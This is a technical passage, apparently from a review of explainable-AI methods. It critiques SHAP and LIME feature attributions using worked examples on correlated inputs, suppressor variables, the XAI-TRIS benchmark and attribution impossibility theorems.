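A defender of SHAP can reply that Shapley values measure an input's average contribution, which differs from logical sufficiency. Huang and Marques-Silva mention a similar objection to older work, that some methods aim to rank inputs rather than pick out sufficient sets. They answer by citing Štrumbelj and Kononenko, who introduced much of the method before SHAP and said that a feature with no influence on the prediction gets a contribution of 0.

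Mathematically, that promise covers only inputs that change nothing whichever other inputs are known. The missing guarantor is not such an input, because learning of it first lowers the chance of approval from 75 to 50 per cent. Its score of −1/8 is the correct average of −1/4 and 0, so the reply correctly defends the arithmetic. But the reply does not help an applicant who asks whether the missing guarantor counted against him, because the score suggests that it did when it made no difference to his application.

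The defence is weaker when contributions cancel. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) describes a tree with two binary inputs and numerical outputs. If x₁ is 1, the output is 1. If x₁ is 0, the output is 3/2 when x₂ is 1 and −1/2 when x₂ is 0. At (1, 1), the average output is 3/4 when neither input is known, 1 when only x₁ is known, 5/4 when only x₂ is known and 1 when both are known. Learning x₁ first raises the average by 1/4, and learning it second lowers the average by 1/4, so its Shapley value is 0. x₂ is irrelevant here because x₁ = 1 already fixes the output, yet it gets 1/4, the whole difference between the prediction and the average.

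The average contribution of x₁ is zero, but x₁ changed the expected output in both orders and determined it each time. The user therefore cannot tell from a score of 0 whether an input did nothing or its effects cancelled.

Smooth functions behave the same way. One example is the product x₁x₂, with both inputs ranging from −1 to 3 as in the previous section. At the point (0, −1), x₁ is 0, so the output is 0 whatever x₂ is. Yet SHAP gives 0 to x₁ and −1 to x₂. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) extends the critique to regression models in general. In sums of one-input terms, however, every input whose term varies is relevant, so an irrelevant input always scores zero. A relevant input can still score zero, as x₁ does for |x₁| at x₁ = 1.

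Relevance has weaknesses as a standard of importance too. An irrelevant input can still matter if another input is wrong, so Marques-Silva and Huang go too far in calling it absolutely unimportant for the prediction. If the lender discovers that the applicant's income was recorded wrongly, the approval would survive only with a guarantor. Relevance also treats a rare combination of values like a common one, because a single exception breaks a guarantee.

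Relevance also has no degrees. In 100x₁ + 0.001x₂, both inputs are relevant at every point, because neither alone fixes the output exactly. To address this, the critics treat outputs as equal when they differ by no more than a chosen tolerance, but which inputs are relevant then depends on the tolerance. For 3x₁ + x₂ at point A, both inputs are relevant at any tolerance below 3.9. From 3.9 up to 6.3, x₁ alone is enough to keep the output within the tolerance, so x₂ is irrelevant. From 6.3 up to 10.2, either input alone is enough, so x₂ becomes relevant again.

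As critics argue, a SHAP ranking can point to the wrong inputs for someone who wants to contest or reverse a single decision. But if the aim is to compare a case with the average one, it may still be right to give an irrelevant input a score.

### A different value function

In 2023 Huang and Marques-Silva doubted that anyone could repair Shapley values for this purpose, and proposed counting how often each input occurs in the minimal sufficient sets, giving smaller sets more weight. In *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024), Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva kept the Shapley formula and blamed only the value function. They cite related proposals by Biradar and colleagues, who borrow measures of voting power from political science, and by Yu and colleagues. *The Explanation Game – Rekindled* (2025), a separate work from the similarly titled 2019 paper, adopts a value function inspired by Shapley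 and Shubik's 1954 study of voting.

In a vote, a coalition either wins or loses, and a member's power is the share of orderings in which joining turns a losing coalition into a winning one. The same measure applies to a model if v(S) is 1 when S is sufficient for the prediction and 0 otherwise. An irrelevant input always has a score of zero because adding it never makes an insufficient set sufficient, while a relevant input always has a score above zero. The last column gives these scores for this section's examples and for the linear function.

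| Function and point | Minimal sufficient sets | SHAP | Sufficiency scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ or x₂, at (1, 0) | {x₁} | 3/8, −1/8 | 1, 0 |
| Tree with numerical outputs, at (1, 1) | {x₁} | 0, 1/4 | 1, 0 |
| Switch, at (1, 1, 1) | {x₁, x₂}, {x₂, x₃} | 0, 3/8, 1/8 | 1/6, 2/3, 1/6 |
| Four-input rule, at (0, 0, 0, 0) | {x₂, x₃, x₄} | 0.17, −0.12, −0.12, −0.12 | 0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| 3x₁ + x₂, at A | {x₁, x₂} | 0.3, 1.9 | 1/2, 1/2 |

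The new scores resolve every conflict in the first four rows, but they discard information that SHAP values contain. They are never negative and always add up to 1, so they show neither the direction of an effect nor its size. For the step function at the start of this section, x₁ scores 1 on both sides of the threshold. For a linear function with no tolerance, every input with a non-zero coefficient gets an equal share at every point, so x₁ and x₂ each score 1/2 even in 100x₁ + 0.001x₂.

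A milder change keeps the averaging but replaces each output with 1 if it equals the prediction being explained and with 0 if it does not. For the tree with numerical outputs, this gives 1/2 to x₁ and 0 to x₂. It changes nothing for "x₁ or x₂", where the outputs are already 1 and 0, so the missing guarantor still gets −1/8. Létoffé and colleagues also offer a simple modification of the SHAP software that removes some of the known problems and adds almost no running time.

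Full repair is harder to compute because sufficiency must hold for every possible input, whereas averages can be estimated from a sample of outputs. Huang and Marques-Silva pointed out that for one broad class of logical circuits, exact Shapley values are quick to compute, but deciding whether an input is relevant is NP-complete, which means no fast general method is known and most computer scientists doubt one exists. Any score that is zero for exactly the irrelevant inputs would show which inputs are relevant, so it must be at least as hard to compute. For decision trees, deciding relevance is fast. For models that nobody can analyse directly, Létoffé and colleagues define sufficiency relative to a sample of the model's behaviour, so it guarantees the prediction only for the cases in that sample.

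## Correlated inputs and inputs the function ignores

The worked examples so far have used independent inputs, for which marginal and conditional SHAP agree. In real tables, inputs such as age and years of work experience are correlated, and the two forms give different scores. The difference is clearest for an input that the function ignores.

In the function f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, changing x₂ never changes the output. If both inputs are normally distributed with mean 0, standard deviation 1 and a correlation of 0.9, the average output is 0, and the two value functions differ in only one of their four values.

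| Known inputs | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ | x₁ | x₁ |
| x₂ | 0 | 0.9x₂ |
| Both | x₁ | x₁ |

When only x₂ is known, marginal SHAP fills in x₁ from the whole background data, where it averages 0. Conditional SHAP fills it in from cases with the same x₂, where it averages 0.9x₂. The Shapley formula then gives the conditional scores

φ₁ = ½ (x₁ − 0) + ½ (x₁ − 0.9x₂) = x₁ − 0.45x₂

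φ₂ = ½ (0.9x₂ − 0) + ½ (x₁ − x₁) = 0.45x₂.

For marginal SHAP, the same formula gives x₁ and 0, so the scores are 1 and 0 at both (1, 1) and (1, −1). The conditional scores are 0.55 and 0.45 at (1, 1), and 1.45 and −0.45 at (1, −1). Given only that x₂ = −1, the expected output is −0.9, so x₁ gets extra credit for raising it to 1.

LIME draws each input separately, so it gives x₂ a score of zero, as marginal SHAP does.

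*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* works through the extreme case of correlation, in which two binary inputs always have the same value. For f = x₁ at (1, 1), the output is ½ above its average, and conditional SHAP attributes ¼ to x₁ and ¼ to x₂, even though the function ignores x₂.

### Combinations that never occur

To get that zero, marginal SHAP and LIME run the model on combinations of values that rarely occur in real cases. To explain (1, 1), marginal SHAP holds x₁ at 1 and draws x₂ from the whole background. In real cases with x₁ = 1, x₂ averages 0.9 with a standard deviation of 0.44. More than a third of the drawn values are over three standard deviations from 0.9, compared with about one in 370 of those real cases. With binned LIME, one sample in 16 combines an x₁ from the top quarter of the data with an x₂ from the bottom quarter, compared with about one real case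 in 15,000.

Evaluating the function at unrealistic combinations of inputs does no harm when the function is x₁, because x₂ has no effect anywhere. But when the function is a trained model, its training data contains no 20-year-old with 30 years of work experience, so its output for one is an extrapolation that nobody has had reason to check. *shapr* (2025), which describes software for conditional SHAP, argues that the model's output has little practical relevance at such points.

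If x₁ and x₂ are always equal in the data, the three functions below give the same output for every real case, so we could not distinguish them with any amount of real data.

| Function | Marginal SHAP at (1, 1) | Conditional SHAP at (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| x₂ | 0, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| 5x₁ − 4x₂ | 5, −4 | 0.5, 0.5 |

*InstaSHAP* cites earlier work that criticises marginal methods for overemphasising the algebra of a model at the expense of the statistics of the data. The third row is an example, because the score of −4 for x₂ depends entirely on cases where x₁ and x₂ differ, which never occur in the data. However, if a faulty sensor reported x₂ as 0 while x₁ stayed at 1, the three functions would return 1, 0 and 5, and only the marginal scores reflect this difference.

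People can also exploit this weakness to make a biased model look harmless.

### The difficulty of estimating conditional SHAP

Conditional SHAP avoids unrealistic combinations of inputs, but for every subset of known inputs it needs the distribution of the remaining inputs given those values. In the worked example, that distribution follows from the correlation. In practice it is usually unknown, as *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) notes, and the scores depend on how one estimates it.

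The most obvious estimate averages the model's output over the data rows that match the known values exactly. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* shows that this fails badly with continuous inputs. If the explained point is in the data and no other row shares any of its values, whichever input comes first identifies the row and receives the whole difference between the prediction and the average, while the others receive nothing. Averaging over all orders then gives every input an equal share, whatever the function. In the example above, both inputs would score 0.5 at (1, 1) and at (1, −1). The correct conditional scores are 0.55 and 0.45 at (1, 1), and 1.45 and −0.45 at (1, −1). Counting nearby rows as matches helps, but the scores then depend on how close a row must be to count, and the paper found no clear rule for choosing that distance.

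Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, modified Kernel SHAP to estimate the conditional distribution in several ways. One assumes that the inputs are jointly normal, which reduces the problem to means and correlations. Another weights the rows of data by their distance from the known values. The weighting worked well when few inputs were known, and the normal assumption worked better when many were, so Aas, Jullum and Løland recommend combining the two methods.

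Conditional scores also depend on which inputs the calculation includes, even if the function ignores some of them. Leaving x₂ out of the calculation above would raise the score of x₁ at (1, 1) from 0.55 to 1, with the same function, point and data. This explains the claim in *The many Shapley values for model explanation* that conditional SHAP is not linear, meaning that the scores for a sum of two functions need not equal the sums of their separate scores. The paper calculates scores for y² using only y, for x using only x, and for y² + x using both inputs. When all three calculations include both inputs, y gets 11.25 for y², 2 for x and 13.25 for y² + x, so the scores add up.

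### The dispute over the two forms

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP in the conditional form but computed the marginal form, so later researchers have argued over whether to bring the software closer to the definition or change the definition to fit the software.

*The many Shapley values for model explanation* argues that conditional SHAP violates an axiom it calls Dummy, which requires a score of zero for any input that never affects the output. The Shapley formula guarantees a zero score only for an input that never changes v(S), and x₂ does change v(S) under the conditional value function. In the paper's example, a linear model fitted to data on 442 diabetes patients used three of the ten inputs, but conditional SHAP gave non-zero scores to the other seven. An auditor who had required a model to ignore a sensitive input could wrongly conclude from such a score that the model used it.

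*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* reaches the same conclusion with a causal argument. It separates a property of a person, such as income, from the number that someone enters into the program. Income and age may be related in the world, but only the entered numbers cause the program's output, and changing the entered income does not change the entered age. To find the effect of the entered income, one should therefore draw the other entries from their usual distribution, as marginal SHAP does, and not from people with a matching income. On this view, Lundberg and Lee were wrong to define SHAP with the conditional distribution, and the marginal distribution they used as an approximation is the correct choice. Better estimates of the conditional distribution would then make SHAP worse.

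Aas and colleagues take the opposite view, that Kernel SHAP can give a completely wrong answer when inputs are strongly dependent. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) cites a further argument, that only the conditional form is consistent with the standard axioms of probability. This is correct if v(S) means the output a person should expect if they know only the inputs in S. For example, someone who knows that x₂ is 1 should not expect an output of 0. But it does not follow that v(S) must have this meaning.

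Both sides ran experiments, but these could not settle the dispute because each side took the values its own method estimates as the truth. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* used 561 measurements from smartphone sensors. In each of 1,000 runs, it picked four at random and fitted a linear model that predicted one from the other three. It counted the centred contributions as correct, which for a linear function are the marginal SHAP values, and marginal SHAP came much closer to them than conditional SHAP did. Aas and colleagues simulated data with known distributions and took the conditional Shapley values as the truth. In one test with ten skewed inputs, the average error was 1.18 for Kernel SHAP and 0.20 for their best method. For f = x₁ at (1, 1), each side would count the other's score for x₂ as wrong by 0.45.

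Choosing conditional SHAP over Kernel SHAP can reverse an explanation. Aas and colleagues applied both to a model that predicted mortgage default from 28 summaries of customers' bank accounts, then added up the scores within groups of related inputs. For one customer, the group that raised the predicted risk most under conditional SHAP lowered it most under Kernel SHAP. Aas and colleagues trusted the conditional result because of their simulations, which had treated conditional values as correct.

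Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice between marginal and conditional SHAP depends on the purpose. Marginal SHAP is true to the model because it credits only inputs that the model uses, while conditional SHAP is true to the data because it spreads credit among inputs that carry the same information. They tested each form on a task meant to suit it.

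For the first, they trained a logistic regression on loans from LendingClub, an online lender, to predict default. They ranked each applicant's inputs by SHAP value, replaced up to ten of them with their averages, one after another, and recorded how far the predicted log odds of default fell. The log odds fell far more with the marginal ranking than with the conditional one. This result was nearly guaranteed, because in a linear model an input's marginal SHAP value is exactly how much the prediction falls when that input is set to its average. The test shows that marginal scores can identify which inputs to change to lower the model's prediction, but applicants can't change some inputs, such as their age.

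The second test is more informative, because neither form of SHAP defines the right answer. Chen and colleagues took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes plus noise. They fitted a Lasso, a linear model that tends to keep one input from a correlated group and drop the rest. Ranking genes by conditional SHAP recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by marginal SHAP. The likely reason is that the Lasso often kept the wrong gene from a group, and conditional SHAP raised the right one in the ranking by spreading credit across the group. If the model has already picked the right input, as in f = x₁ when x₁ determines the outcome, spreading the credit only takes some away from that input. Chen and colleagues also found that marginal SHAP did about as well when they used an elastic net, a linear model that itself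 shares weight among correlated inputs. The elastic net took seconds to fit, while the conditional calculation took six hours.

In their third example, Chen and colleagues predicted five-year mortality for 25,535 people in a US health survey from age, income, blood pressure and waist measurement. Conditional SHAP also gave credit to body mass index, which the model did not use. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* would treat this credit as an error, but Chen and colleagues suggest it could help detect a model that relies on a sensitive input indirectly, through inputs correlated with it. They admit that one could check the correlations instead. That seems better, because a conditional score alone does not show whether the model uses the input or only something related to it.

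Chen and colleagues consider marginal SHAP the best choice for most applications, where the aim is to explain the model itself. *Epistemic values in feature importance methods* (2021) objects that this preference is a value judgement, and that taking the model out of its context is unhelpful for assessing its effects on real populations. The objection has some force, but conditional SHAP does not supply that context either. Raising x₂ by 1 in the world could raise the output by 0.9 if x₂ were a cause of x₁, but would not change the output if x₁ were the cause of x₂. Conditional SHAP gives x₂ the same 0.45 at (1, 1) in both cases.

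Researchers still disagree about whether to use conditional or marginal Shapley values. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* describes the conditional form as standard, while the most widely used software computes the marginal form. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still presents the choice in the terms that Chen and colleagues used, and computes both forms for a fairness audit on US census data. Readers need to know which form produced an input's SHAP score before concluding that the model uses that input.

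### Inputs that only cancel noise

Marginal SHAP always gives an ignored input a score of zero, but an input with a high score may still be unrelated to the outcome the model predicts. A suppressor is an input that is unrelated to the outcome but helps to predict it by removing noise from another input. In photographs, for example, a patch of background may show how bright the lighting was, which lets a model correct the brightness of the object it is trained to detect.

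Suppose x₁ is the outcome plus noise and x₂ is the noise alone. The function f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ − x₂ then recovers the outcome exactly. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) uses this example to show that the coefficients, 1 and −1, make the two inputs look equally important. For the calculation, let the outcome and the noise be independent standard normal variables.

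The function is linear, so the marginal SHAP values are x₁ and −x₂. For the conditional values, knowing only x₁ gives an expected outcome of x₁/2, because the outcome accounts for half of the variance of x₁. Knowing only x₂ gives 0, because noise reveals nothing about the outcome. The scores are therefore

φ₁ = ½ (x₁/2) + ½ (x₁ − x₂) = ¾x₁ − ½x₂

φ₂ = ½ (0) + ½ (x₁ − x₂ − x₁/2) = ¼x₁ − ½x₂.

| Outcome | Noise | x₁, x₂ | Marginal SHAP | Conditional SHAP |
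|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 0, −1 | 0, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1, 1 | 1, −1 | 0.25, −0.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 2, 1 | 2, −1 | 1, 0 |

In the first row, marginal SHAP attributes the outcome of 1 entirely to the noise, x₂. Over many cases, the mean absolute score of x₂ is 71 per cent of that of x₁ under marginal SHAP and 45 per cent under conditional SHAP. Conditional SHAP gives x₂ a nonzero score because x₁ depends on both the outcome and the noise, so once x₁ is known, a low noise value means that the outcome must have been high.

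Unbinned LIME returns the slopes, 1 and −1. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) derived the scores of several methods for a similar two-input classification problem and found that SHAP and LIME both assign non-zero importance to a suppressor when the inputs are correlated.

*Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) argues that such scores defeat the purposes people want explanations for. In the example, more noise would raise x₁ and x₂ equally without changing the outcome or the prediction, so acting on the noise would not improve the outcome. A high score for a protected attribute such as sex need not mean that the model predicts from it, because the model may be using sex only to remove its influence from another input. *Feature salience* (2026) gives the case of a watermark on images, which could receive a high score as a suppressor even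 though the model had not learned to use it as a shortcut to the answer.

### The XAI-TRIS benchmark

Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, built a benchmark that treats scores for suppressors as errors. They generated images of 64 by 64 pixels containing tetrominoes, the four-block shapes from the game Tetris, on a noisy background. A model had to sort the images into two classes, in one of four ways:

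- In the linear task, one class has a T shape near the top left and the other an L shape near the bottom right, added to the background.
- The multiplicative task uses the same shapes and positions but multiplies the background by them.
- In the third task, the shape appears anywhere in the image and in any of four rotations.
- In the XOR task, every image has both shapes, each either brighter or darker than the background. The class depends on whether the two match.

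The background was either independent noise in every pixel, the same noise after smoothing, or a photograph. Smoothing creates suppressors because it gives neighbouring pixels nearly the same background level. A model can then detect the shape more easily by subtracting a pixel just outside it from one inside it.

Clark and colleagues trained a logistic regression, a plain neural network and a convolutional network on 40,000 images per dataset, but did not use the logistic regression on the three non-linear tasks. They kept only settings in which the models reached about 80 per cent accuracy or more, and applied sixteen attribution methods, including LIME and SHAP. They treated the pixels belonging to the shapes as the correct answer. One measure was the share of the total attribution that fell on those pixels. At the first point in the table above, where only x₁ would count as correct, marginal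 SHAP would score 0 on this measure and conditional SHAP 0.5. Another measure was how far the attribution would have to move to match the shapes.

Smoothing the background usually lowered the scores, most clearly for shapes that moved. No method was best throughout. LIME often failed to produce sensible maps with any of the models. On smoothed backgrounds, a Laplace filter, which marks edges in an image without using the model, beat nearly every attribution method in the XOR and moving-shape tasks.

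Clark and colleagues attribute the drop to suppressors, which is plausible, but they also changed the strength of the shapes to keep the tasks solvable. In the task with moving shapes, the shape's weight in the image was 0.575 on independent noise and 0.375 on smoothed noise. In the multiplicative task, the weights were 0.64 and 0.04. Only the XOR task used the same weight for both kinds of noise, so the other comparisons mix the effect of suppressors with that of a fainter shape.

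The deeper objection is that these scores should not count as errors. Of the five candidates for true importance in the first section, only association with the outcome gives x₂ a zero in x₁ − x₂. The function uses x₂, its slope is −1, its centred contribution is −x₂, and it is relevant to every prediction. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), on which the benchmark builds, notes that suppressors improve predictions. Without x₂, the best prediction would be x₁/2, which leaves half of the outcome's variance unexplained. A score of zero for x₂ would mislead an engineer who needs to know which sensors the model depends on.

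The benchmark's accuracy figures support this objection. In the linear task, the logistic regression classified 89.7 per cent of images correctly on independent noise and all of them on smoothed noise, even though the shapes were fainter there. It almost certainly did this by using the surrounding pixels to cancel the background. A map that highlights those pixels describes the model accurately but gets a lower score for doing so. The Laplace filter's success also supports the objection. The filter does not use the model, so it can score highest only if the test rewards finding the shapes over describing what the model does.

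Association with the outcome is also hard to apply consistently as a test of importance. In the XOR task, each pixel of the T shape is brighter than the background in half the images of each class, so on its own it has no association with the class. It is informative only together with the L shape, just as the noise x₂ is informative only together with x₁. Yet Clark and colleagues count the T pixel as important and would not count x₂. Their definition allows for this by including inputs that are tied to the outcome "by construction". Someone who built the data can apply that rule, but the statistics of a real dataset do not show how the data were generated. *cc-Shapley* (2026) accordingly argues that measuring the importance of several inputs together requires causal context.

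Clark and colleagues defend their standard by pointing out that people often expect an explanation to identify inputs that are truly related to the outcome. The results are good evidence that LIME and SHAP do not meet this expectation. Clark and colleagues also acknowledge a risk, which they call far-fetched, that someone might reject a suitable method because a benchmark is too strict. According to *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, the extent to which suppressors distort explanations outside such benchmarks is hard to estimate and likely to differ between fields.

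### Removing the correlation first

Chen and colleagues suggest that rewriting a model in terms of independent underlying factors would remove the conflict between the two forms of SHAP. In the suppressor example, those factors are the outcome and the noise. The function then equals the outcome, so both forms give the noise an attribution of zero.

*The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) tests a practical version of this idea on the smoothed XAI-TRIS backgrounds. Whitening transforms the inputs so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance. The hypothesis was that explanations would then concentrate more on the informative pixels.

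There are many ways to whiten the same data, and they give different answers in the two-input example. The symmetric way, which changes each input as little as possible, turns the function into 0.89z₁ − 0.45z₂, where z₁ and z₂ are the new versions of x₁ and x₂. The noise's mean absolute score falls from 71 to 50 per cent of the other input's. Another way is to keep one input, apart from its scale, and remove from the other whatever the first predicts. Keeping x₂ leaves only the outcome in z₁, so the noise scores zero. Keeping x₁ gives 0.71z₁ − 0.71z₂, which makes the two inputs equally important. A user must already know which input is the noise to choose the version that gives it a score of zero.

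## Two functions with the same SHAP value and opposite slopes

Even with a single input, where nothing can correlate or interact, an attribution may not show whether the output rises or falls when the input increases. Take f(x) = x and g(x) = (8 + 5x − 6x²)/7, with x uniform between −2 and 2. Both functions equal 1 at x = 1 and average 0 over the data, so SHAP gives x a score of 1 in both. Yet the slope at x = 1 is +1 for f and −1 for g. Raising x to 1.1 raises f to 1.1 and lowers g to 0.89.

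| At x = 1 | f | g |
|---|---|---|
| Slope | 1 | −1 |
| Marginal SHAP | 1 | 1 |
| Binned LIME, just below the bin edge | 0.67 | 1.62 |
| Binned LIME, just above the bin edge | 2 | 0.29 |
| Unbinned LIME, 1 input | 1 | −0.38 |
| Unbinned LIME, 2 inputs | 1 | −0.09 |
| Unbinned LIME, 3 inputs | 1 | 0.08 |
| Unbinned LIME, 10 inputs | 1 | 0.46 |

The point lies on a bin edge, and binned LIME gives g a positive score on both sides of it, because g's average in either adjacent bin is higher than its average across the other three bins. Unbinned LIME gets the sign right with one input but wrong when the data contain two more inputs that g ignores. The default bandwidth widens as inputs are added, which shifts the centre of LIME's neighbourhood towards the mean of the data. g peaks at x = 0.42. With one input, the neighbourhood is centred at 0.64, where g is falling, and with three it is centred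 at 0.37, where g is rising. Drawing the samples around the point instead would give the correct −1 in every case.

Other functions with the same SHAP value as f and g are easy to find. Every function of the form x + c(x² + x/3 − 4/3) equals 1 at x = 1 and averages 0, so SHAP gives all of them a score of 1. Their slopes at that point are 1 + 7c/3, which can be any number. Setting c to 0 gives f, −6/7 gives g, and −3/7 gives a function that is flat at x = 1. The slope can vary because a parabola has three coefficients, and the prediction and the SHAP value give only two equations for them.

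A second SHAP value would distinguish the two functions, since their SHAP values at x = 1.1 are 1.1 and 0.89. But with one input, a SHAP value is just the output minus a constant, so the second value gives no more information than running the function at 1.1.

### The impossibility theorem

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved a general result of this kind. They treat a question about a model as a hypothesis test. In the recourse task, a user asks whether the output rises or falls as one input changes by up to δ. In the spurious-features task, the user asks whether the output stays constant or varies significantly over that range, for example to check whether an image classifier relies on a watermark.

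A test takes the attribution and returns a probability of rejecting a null hypothesis, such as "the model is constant in this input". Sensitivity is the probability of rejecting the hypothesis when it is false, and specificity is the probability of keeping it when it is true. A perfect test scores 1 on both. A test that flips a biased coin and rejects with probability r has sensitivity r and specificity 1 − r for any model.

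The theorem applies to attribution methods that are complete (another name for locally accurate) and linear. Linearity here means that in a sum of one-input terms, each input gets the attribution it would get if its term were the whole function. By completeness, that attribution is the term's value at the point minus the term's average. Any method with both properties therefore returns the centred contributions on every such sum, whatever it returns for other functions.

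The theorem also assumes that the model class can represent piecewise linear functions. An ordinary neural network with ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero, meets this condition.

The proof constructs functions that pair any SHAP value with any local behaviour. For example, suppose a function equals x between 0.9 and 1.1 and about 6.26 elsewhere, with very steep lines joining the pieces. Its average is 6, so its SHAP value at x = 1 is 1 − 6 = −5, even though its slope there is 1. Replacing x with 2 − x inside the interval reverses the slope but leaves the SHAP value at −5.

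Now consider two functions with the same score, one for which the null hypothesis is true and one for which it is false. The test sees only the score, so it rejects with the same probability r in both cases. Its guaranteed sensitivity is then at most r and its guaranteed specificity at most 1 − r, which gives

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

No test based on the attribution is guaranteed to do better than flipping a biased coin. Drawing more samples would not help, because this limit holds even when the scores are exact.

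This is a worst-case guarantee over a class of models, so it does not show how often a user would go wrong in practice. Errors can be common even for simple functions. For f(x) = x, the rule "a positive score means raising the input raises the output" is right only where x is above 0, which is half of the data. For g, it is right for 40 per cent of the data.

### Which methods the theorem covers

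Integrated gradients, like marginal SHAP, is complete and linear. This method for neural networks averages the slope along a straight line from a baseline to the point being explained, then multiplies by the distance travelled. It uses only slopes, but adding up slopes along a path gives the difference in output between its two ends. With baselines drawn from the data, integrated gradients therefore gives x a score of 1 for both f and g, so it is no better a guide to local changes than marginal SHAP in this case.

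Bilodeau and colleagues did not settle the case of conditional SHAP. It is complete, but it breaks their linearity condition when inputs are correlated, because it can attribute one input's term to another. Conditional SHAP still gives f and g the same value, because each function has only one input, so there are no correlations and the two forms of SHAP agree.

The theorem does not cover the plain gradient, SmoothGrad or LIME, because their scores need not add up to the prediction minus the average. A method outside the theorem can still be unreliable. Binned LIME satisfies the theorem's linearity condition and fails only completeness, but its scores for f and g still have the same sign.

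The gradient gives the correct answer to the recourse question for a small enough change. At x = 0.4, the slope of g is +0.03, but raising x by 0.1 takes it past the peak and lowers the output from 1.291 to 1.286. Someone planning a change of that size needs the output at 0.5 rather than the slope at 0.4.

*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) drops completeness for another reason, calling it overly restrictive, and keeps only linearity. It starts with indicator functions, which equal 1 inside a region and 0 outside, and adds up their attributions to explain a model. This works because sums of indicators can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range as closely as desired. Dropping completeness removes one of the theorem's assumptions, but a close approximation of the outputs need not preserve the slopes. For example, a staircase of indicators can stay within 0.01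 of f everywhere and still be flat almost everywhere.

### Tests on trained networks

The functions in the proof are artificial, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested attributions on networks trained on real data. For each dataset, they repeatedly trained a network to high accuracy and computed SHAP and integrated gradients for various inputs. They then compared the scores with how the network actually behaved. For the recourse task, they checked whether the network was increasing or decreasing, and for the spurious-features task, whether it was flat or varying.

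Bilodeau and colleagues illustrated the recourse task with a dataset of wine-quality ratings and the spurious-features task with CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. In both, the pairs of sensitivity and specificity lay near the diagonal expected from random guessing. Accuracy was sometimes above 0.5, but guessing can also do that when one answer is more common. If a network's output rises with an input in 80 per cent of cases, always answering "rises" is right 80 per cent of the time.

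The poster by Bilodeau and colleagues shows these results in graphs without summary numbers, so the size of any advantage over guessing is hard to judge. The experiments are still more relevant to users than the theorem, because nobody designed these networks to make the scores fail.

Retraining creates another difficulty, because equally good models can rank strongly correlated inputs differently. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking can then be faithful, stable and complete at once. For gradient-boosted trees, it gives the ratio between the attributions of two such inputs as 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is their correlation. At a correlation of 0.9 the ratio is 5.3. Lean, a program that checks proofs, verified the formula, but this confirms only that the formula follows from the axioms, which may not describe real training exactly. The paper also gives a version with a correction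 factor taken from experiments. The ambiguity between f and g is a separate problem, since it arises with one input and without retraining.

### Running the model on changed inputs

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model on inputs chosen to find it out. To compare the slopes of f and g, two evaluations of each function are enough. Between x = 0.9 and x = 1.1, f rises from 0.9 to 1.1, while g falls from 1.09 to 0.89. The same check on ten inputs, changing each one alone, takes 20 evaluations.

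Two evaluations can miss a bump or a dip between the tested points. To detect whether the output varies anywhere within a distance δ of the point, a test can draw random input values from that range and report variation if any output differs from the output at the point. The test never reports variation for a constant function, so its specificity is 1.

The sensitivity depends on how steep the function can be. If its slope never exceeds L, the output can change by ε only over a stretch at least ε/L wide. The range is 2δ wide, so each random query lands on that stretch with probability at least ε/(2Lδ). Bilodeau and colleagues prove a guarantee of this form, in which the chance of missing the variation shrinks by a constant factor with every query. With L = 10, δ = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, the probability per query is 1 per cent, and 299 queries detect the variation with 95 per cent probability. About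 a hundred evenly spaced queries would certainly find it. If the function can be ten times steeper, both query counts grow roughly tenfold.

With the original limit on steepness, running the random test on each of ten inputs takes 2,990 queries. That is practical for most tabular models and no more than people already use for attributions. An exact marginal SHAP calculation for ten inputs covers 1,024 subsets and needs about 102,000 model outputs with 100 rows of background data.

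The number of queries needed grows quickly with the number of inputs changed together. Testing ten values of one input takes ten queries, but testing every combination of ten values for each of five inputs takes 100,000. Queries can also use combinations that never occur in real data, as can the perturbed samples in LIME and SHAP.

Querying a model gives information only about the model, so queries also detect suppressors, such as the noise x₂ in x₁ − x₂. *Explainable AI needs formalization* therefore lists counterfactual explanations, which report a changed input that would alter the prediction, among the methods that give importance to suppressors.

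### Models with less freedom

The theorem allows any behaviour outside a small neighbourhood, but real models may be more restricted. The effect of a restriction is easy to calculate for one input. Suppose a function averages 0 over the data and equals 1 at x = 1, where its slope is s. Suppose also that its second derivative, the rate at which the slope changes, never exceeds K in size. At any other x, the function differs from its tangent at x = 1 by at most K(x − 1)²/2, which averages 7K/6 over the data. The tangent averages 1 − s and the function averages 0, so s must lie between 1 − 7K/6 and 1 + 7K/6.

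So if K is below 0.86, a SHAP value of 1 at this point guarantees a positive slope. The second derivative of g is −1.71, which allows slopes as low as −1, and g has a slope of −1 here. The objection therefore holds for functions with low curvature. Even then, a user has to divide the score by the input's difference from its mean to get the sign of the slope. The user would also need to know K, and a decision tree has no finite K because its output jumps.

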